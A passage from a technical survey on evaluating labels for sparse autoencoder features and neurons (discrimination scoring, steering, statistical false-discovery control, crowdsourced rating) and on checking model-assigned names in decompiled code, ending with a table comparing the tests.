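None of these tests can show that "plural nouns" fits a hundred other features equally well. McCann proposes discrimination scoring to test this. For each feature, the researcher finds eight neighbours, the features that activate on the most similar sets of texts. The researcher then picks four pairs of texts for each neighbour. In each pair, one text activates the original feature but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not the original. A scoring model is given the original feature's label and rates how likely each text is to activate that feature. The score is the share of pairs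 in which the text that activates the original feature gets the higher rating. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 50%.

McCann estimates that this would take roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score, because there are 32 pairs. That estimate may be too high, since the pairs contain 64 texts in total, fewer than the 100 passages per label in the detection test that Paulo and colleagues priced at about half a cent. Finding the neighbours would take extra computation.

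An alternative is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. This needs no new judgements, but a labelling model could avoid the penalty by varying its wording. McCann hasn't tried either method on model-written labels.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

If a feature is labelled as making the model write about war, a researcher can test the label by amplifying the feature and counting the words about war in the output. Paulo and colleagues built a score on this idea, called intervention scoring, and found that it can explain features that other scores miss. Huang and colleagues also used interventions to test labels in GPT-2, and found that the labels mostly did no better than chance.

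The edit itself needs care. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so replacing the original activation $h$ with an edited reconstruction changes the output even if the edit does nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes,

$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the feature activations before and after the edit and $D$ holds the features' directions. They also suggest comparing the result with an edit of the same size elsewhere, using activation values that occur naturally, and checking whether unrelated outputs change too.

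Ma and colleagues amplified three of the supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, by adding twice the feature's maximum activation. They then tested the model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are large, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. These two drops could mean that the features matter for reasoning, or just that such a strong push damages the model. Testing an equally large push in a random direction would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

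Finding a feature through its activations is a poor substitute for intervening on it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model with two internal numbers that are always equal on ordinary prompts, where the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly on those prompts, but increasing it alone by 1 leaves the output unchanged, whereas the correlation would suggest a rise of 1.

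In real models, the correlation also overstated the effect. For features that Guo and colleagues chose because they correlated strongly with the answer, the correlation typically implied an effect more than a hundred times as large as the one steering produced. Estimates from the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes in the feature's direction, were almost exactly right for small changes. Ranking features by these estimates identified the one with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with three for a more elaborate statistic and one for the strength of the correlation.

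Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt, so it is practical to check many features this way. The estimate becomes unreliable for large changes in activation. At five times a feature's highest observed activation, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size.

Guo and colleagues tested features rather than written labels, so someone must first turn a label into a prediction about the model's output to test it this way. A successful prediction doesn't show when the feature fires. The label may still be right if the prediction fails, because another part of the model may do the same job when the researcher switches the feature off.

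Anyone who tests thousands of features will find some that pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) proposes a way to limit the share of false discoveries in tests that switch features off, even if researchers stop collecting data whenever they like. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares each feature with a "knockoff", a synthetic copy that has similar statistical properties but no connection of its own to the task.

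Enkhbayar applied this method to 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M to test which ones carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. It selected 129, with a target of no more than 10% false discoveries on average. The other 75% may still carry information about the task, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't. A feature can go unselected because another one carries the same information. The method also approximates the activations with a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero. Even a feature that carries information about sentiment can have the wrong label.

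### Paying people to check labels

People can judge whether a concept is present without relying on a scoring model, but having them check a label against a whole dataset is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs far fewer judgements and used it on neurons in two image models. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a label and 15 pictures and selected the pictures that fit. The label's score was the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled concept.

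Most concepts are rare. If lizards appear in one picture in 1,000, then 90 random pictures will contain no lizard about 91% of the time, and the answers will be almost useless for testing the label "lizard". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, mostly choosing pictures that strongly activate the neuron and that SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scores as a good fit for the label.

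On its own, this would make the label look too good, so they weight each answer to correct for it. If $p$ is the probability of drawing a picture at random, $q$ is its probability under the new scheme, and $s(x)$ is what picture $x$ contributes to the correlation, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[s(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,s(x)\right].$$

A picture that is 50 times as likely to appear under the new scheme counts one fiftieth as much. The new scheme needed about a thirtieth as many pictures as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

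The workers also made mistakes, on about 13% of the pictures in a trial. For a concept that appears in one picture in 1,000, that many mistakes would produce far more false sightings than real ones. The researchers therefore combined the answers with a prior estimate $\beta$ of how likely the concept was to be present. If workers are wrong with probability $\eta$, and $r$ out of $m$ of them say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

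$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r}}{\beta(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^r(1-\eta)^{m-r}}.$$

Suppose two workers both say they see a lizard in a picture. Their agreement raises the probability of a lizard to 31% if the prior estimate was 1%, and to 98% if it was 50%. A majority vote would treat the lizard as certain in both cases. Pooling ratings this way, with prior estimates from SigLIP, cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

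Each rating cost $0.004. With two workers rating each of 90 pictures, checking a label cost $0.72, and checking the study's 1,000 labels cost $720. The researchers compare this with an estimated $108,000 for the same accuracy without the two methods, which together cut the cost by a factor of about 150. Having three workers check every picture in the dataset would have cost even more, around $600 per label.

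Even the best of the five labelling methods had an average correlation of only 0.19, although the workers' mistakes probably lowered it somewhat. That method used SigLIP to write its labels, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it still came first without SigLIP's estimates in the pooling.

Checking labels for text features would probably cost more, because reading a passage takes longer than spotting a lizard in an image. Workers without specialist knowledge would also struggle with labels about programming or law. Like the scores it replaces, this correlation only tests how well a label describes the inputs a feature responds to.

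### Why running a program can't check its names

In code, a common way to check a model's rewriting is to compile it and run tests. This doesn't work for names, as two one-line functions show:

```
int larger(int a, int b)  { return a > b ? a : b; }
int smaller(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }
```

Both return `a` if it is greater than `b`, and otherwise return `b`. The name `smaller` is false, but a compiler produces the same instructions for both functions. If someone changes `larger` to `smaller` everywhere in a program, the program will still pass every test that it passed before. (A program that looks up its own functions by name while running is an exception, but then the failure has nothing to do with whether the name is true.)

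Running the code can expose a false name only if someone bases the test on what the name implies. If a function called `smaller` returns 5 when given 2 and 5, its name is wrong. Such tests work well for names that imply a definite result, but it's hard to know what `handle_request` should return, and a variable inside a function can't be tested this way. A feature's label can be tested similarly, by writing new text that fits the label and checking whether the feature activates.

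For variables, an analyst can trace how the code uses them. Some names imply a particular use:

| If the name suggests | The code should |
|---|---|
| A position, as in `index` | Use it to select an element |
| A result, as in `ret` | Return it |
| A function, as in `cmp` | Call it, or pass it to something that calls it |
| A number of bytes, as in `size` | Use it where a byte count belongs, such as the last argument of `memcpy` |

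These rules would have flagged several of the mistakes described earlier, including the sum named `index`, the variable `ret` that its function never returned, and the swapped arguments in `postorder`. A decompiler records where each variable appears, so a program could apply many of these rules automatically. But the rules only catch names that imply a specific use. They can't catch a variable named `price` that should have been `weight`, because the way a program handles a number doesn't show which of the two it is.

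An analyst can compare a function's name with the calls it makes. If `decrypt_file` calls a library's encryption routine, or `check_password` opens a network connection, the analyst should read the body before trusting the name.

*FidelityGPT* automates a related task, finding faults in decompiled code without the original source. It traces how variables depend on one another to recognise redundant ones, even when their uses are hundreds of lines apart. On 620 functions, 83% of the faults it flagged were real. The only naming fault on its list is a meaningless name, such as the decompiler's `a1`, which is easy to see anyway. The list does not cover a name like `smaller`, which has a clear meaning but is false.

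An analyst can also ask the model to cite the lines that support a name and any that count against it. Reading two or three lines is much quicker than reading the whole function, but the analyst still has to read them, because a model can find a plausible line to defend a wrong name. Asking the model to check its own work may not help, as with the name `attraction` in Guzmán Lorenzo's experiment.

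Good evidence for a name doesn't prove that the model based the name on the code either, since it may have generated the name first and found the evidence afterwards. To test this, researchers have to change the code, as in the experiments with scrambled and altered functions.

A reliable confidence figure would help analysts decide which names to check. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the names marked "80% sure" are right. To measure this, people have to judge whether each name is faithful, not just whether it matches the original. Asking the model several times and counting how often it repeats a name isn't enough, because a model can be consistent without having followed the code, as Claude was with the scrambled vowel counter.

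### Which test catches which error

"Partly" in this table means that the test catches some errors of that kind but routinely misses others.

| Test | Too broad | Too narrow | False | Wrong about the effect | Shared by many features | Not derived from the artifact | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neurons and features** | | | | | | | |
| Non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | |
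| New texts written from the label | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | |
| New texts written from the excerpts | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | One request to a small model per feature |
| Counterexamples in both directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | About 2 GPU hours for up to 20 features, plus model fees |
| Comparison with similar features | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | An estimated 32 detection scores per feature |
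| Steering or removing the feature | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | One backward pass per prompt for a gradient estimate |
| Human raters with importance sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | $0.72 per label, for images |
| **Code** | | | | | | | |
| Recompiling and running existing tests | No | No | No | No | Does not apply | No | |
| Running a test written from the function's name | No | No | Yes | Partly | Does not apply | No | |
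| Tracing a variable's uses or a function's calls | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Does not apply | No | |
| Asking the model for its evidence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Does not apply | No | |
| Changing the code and asking for a new name | No | No | Partly | No | Does not apply | Yes | |
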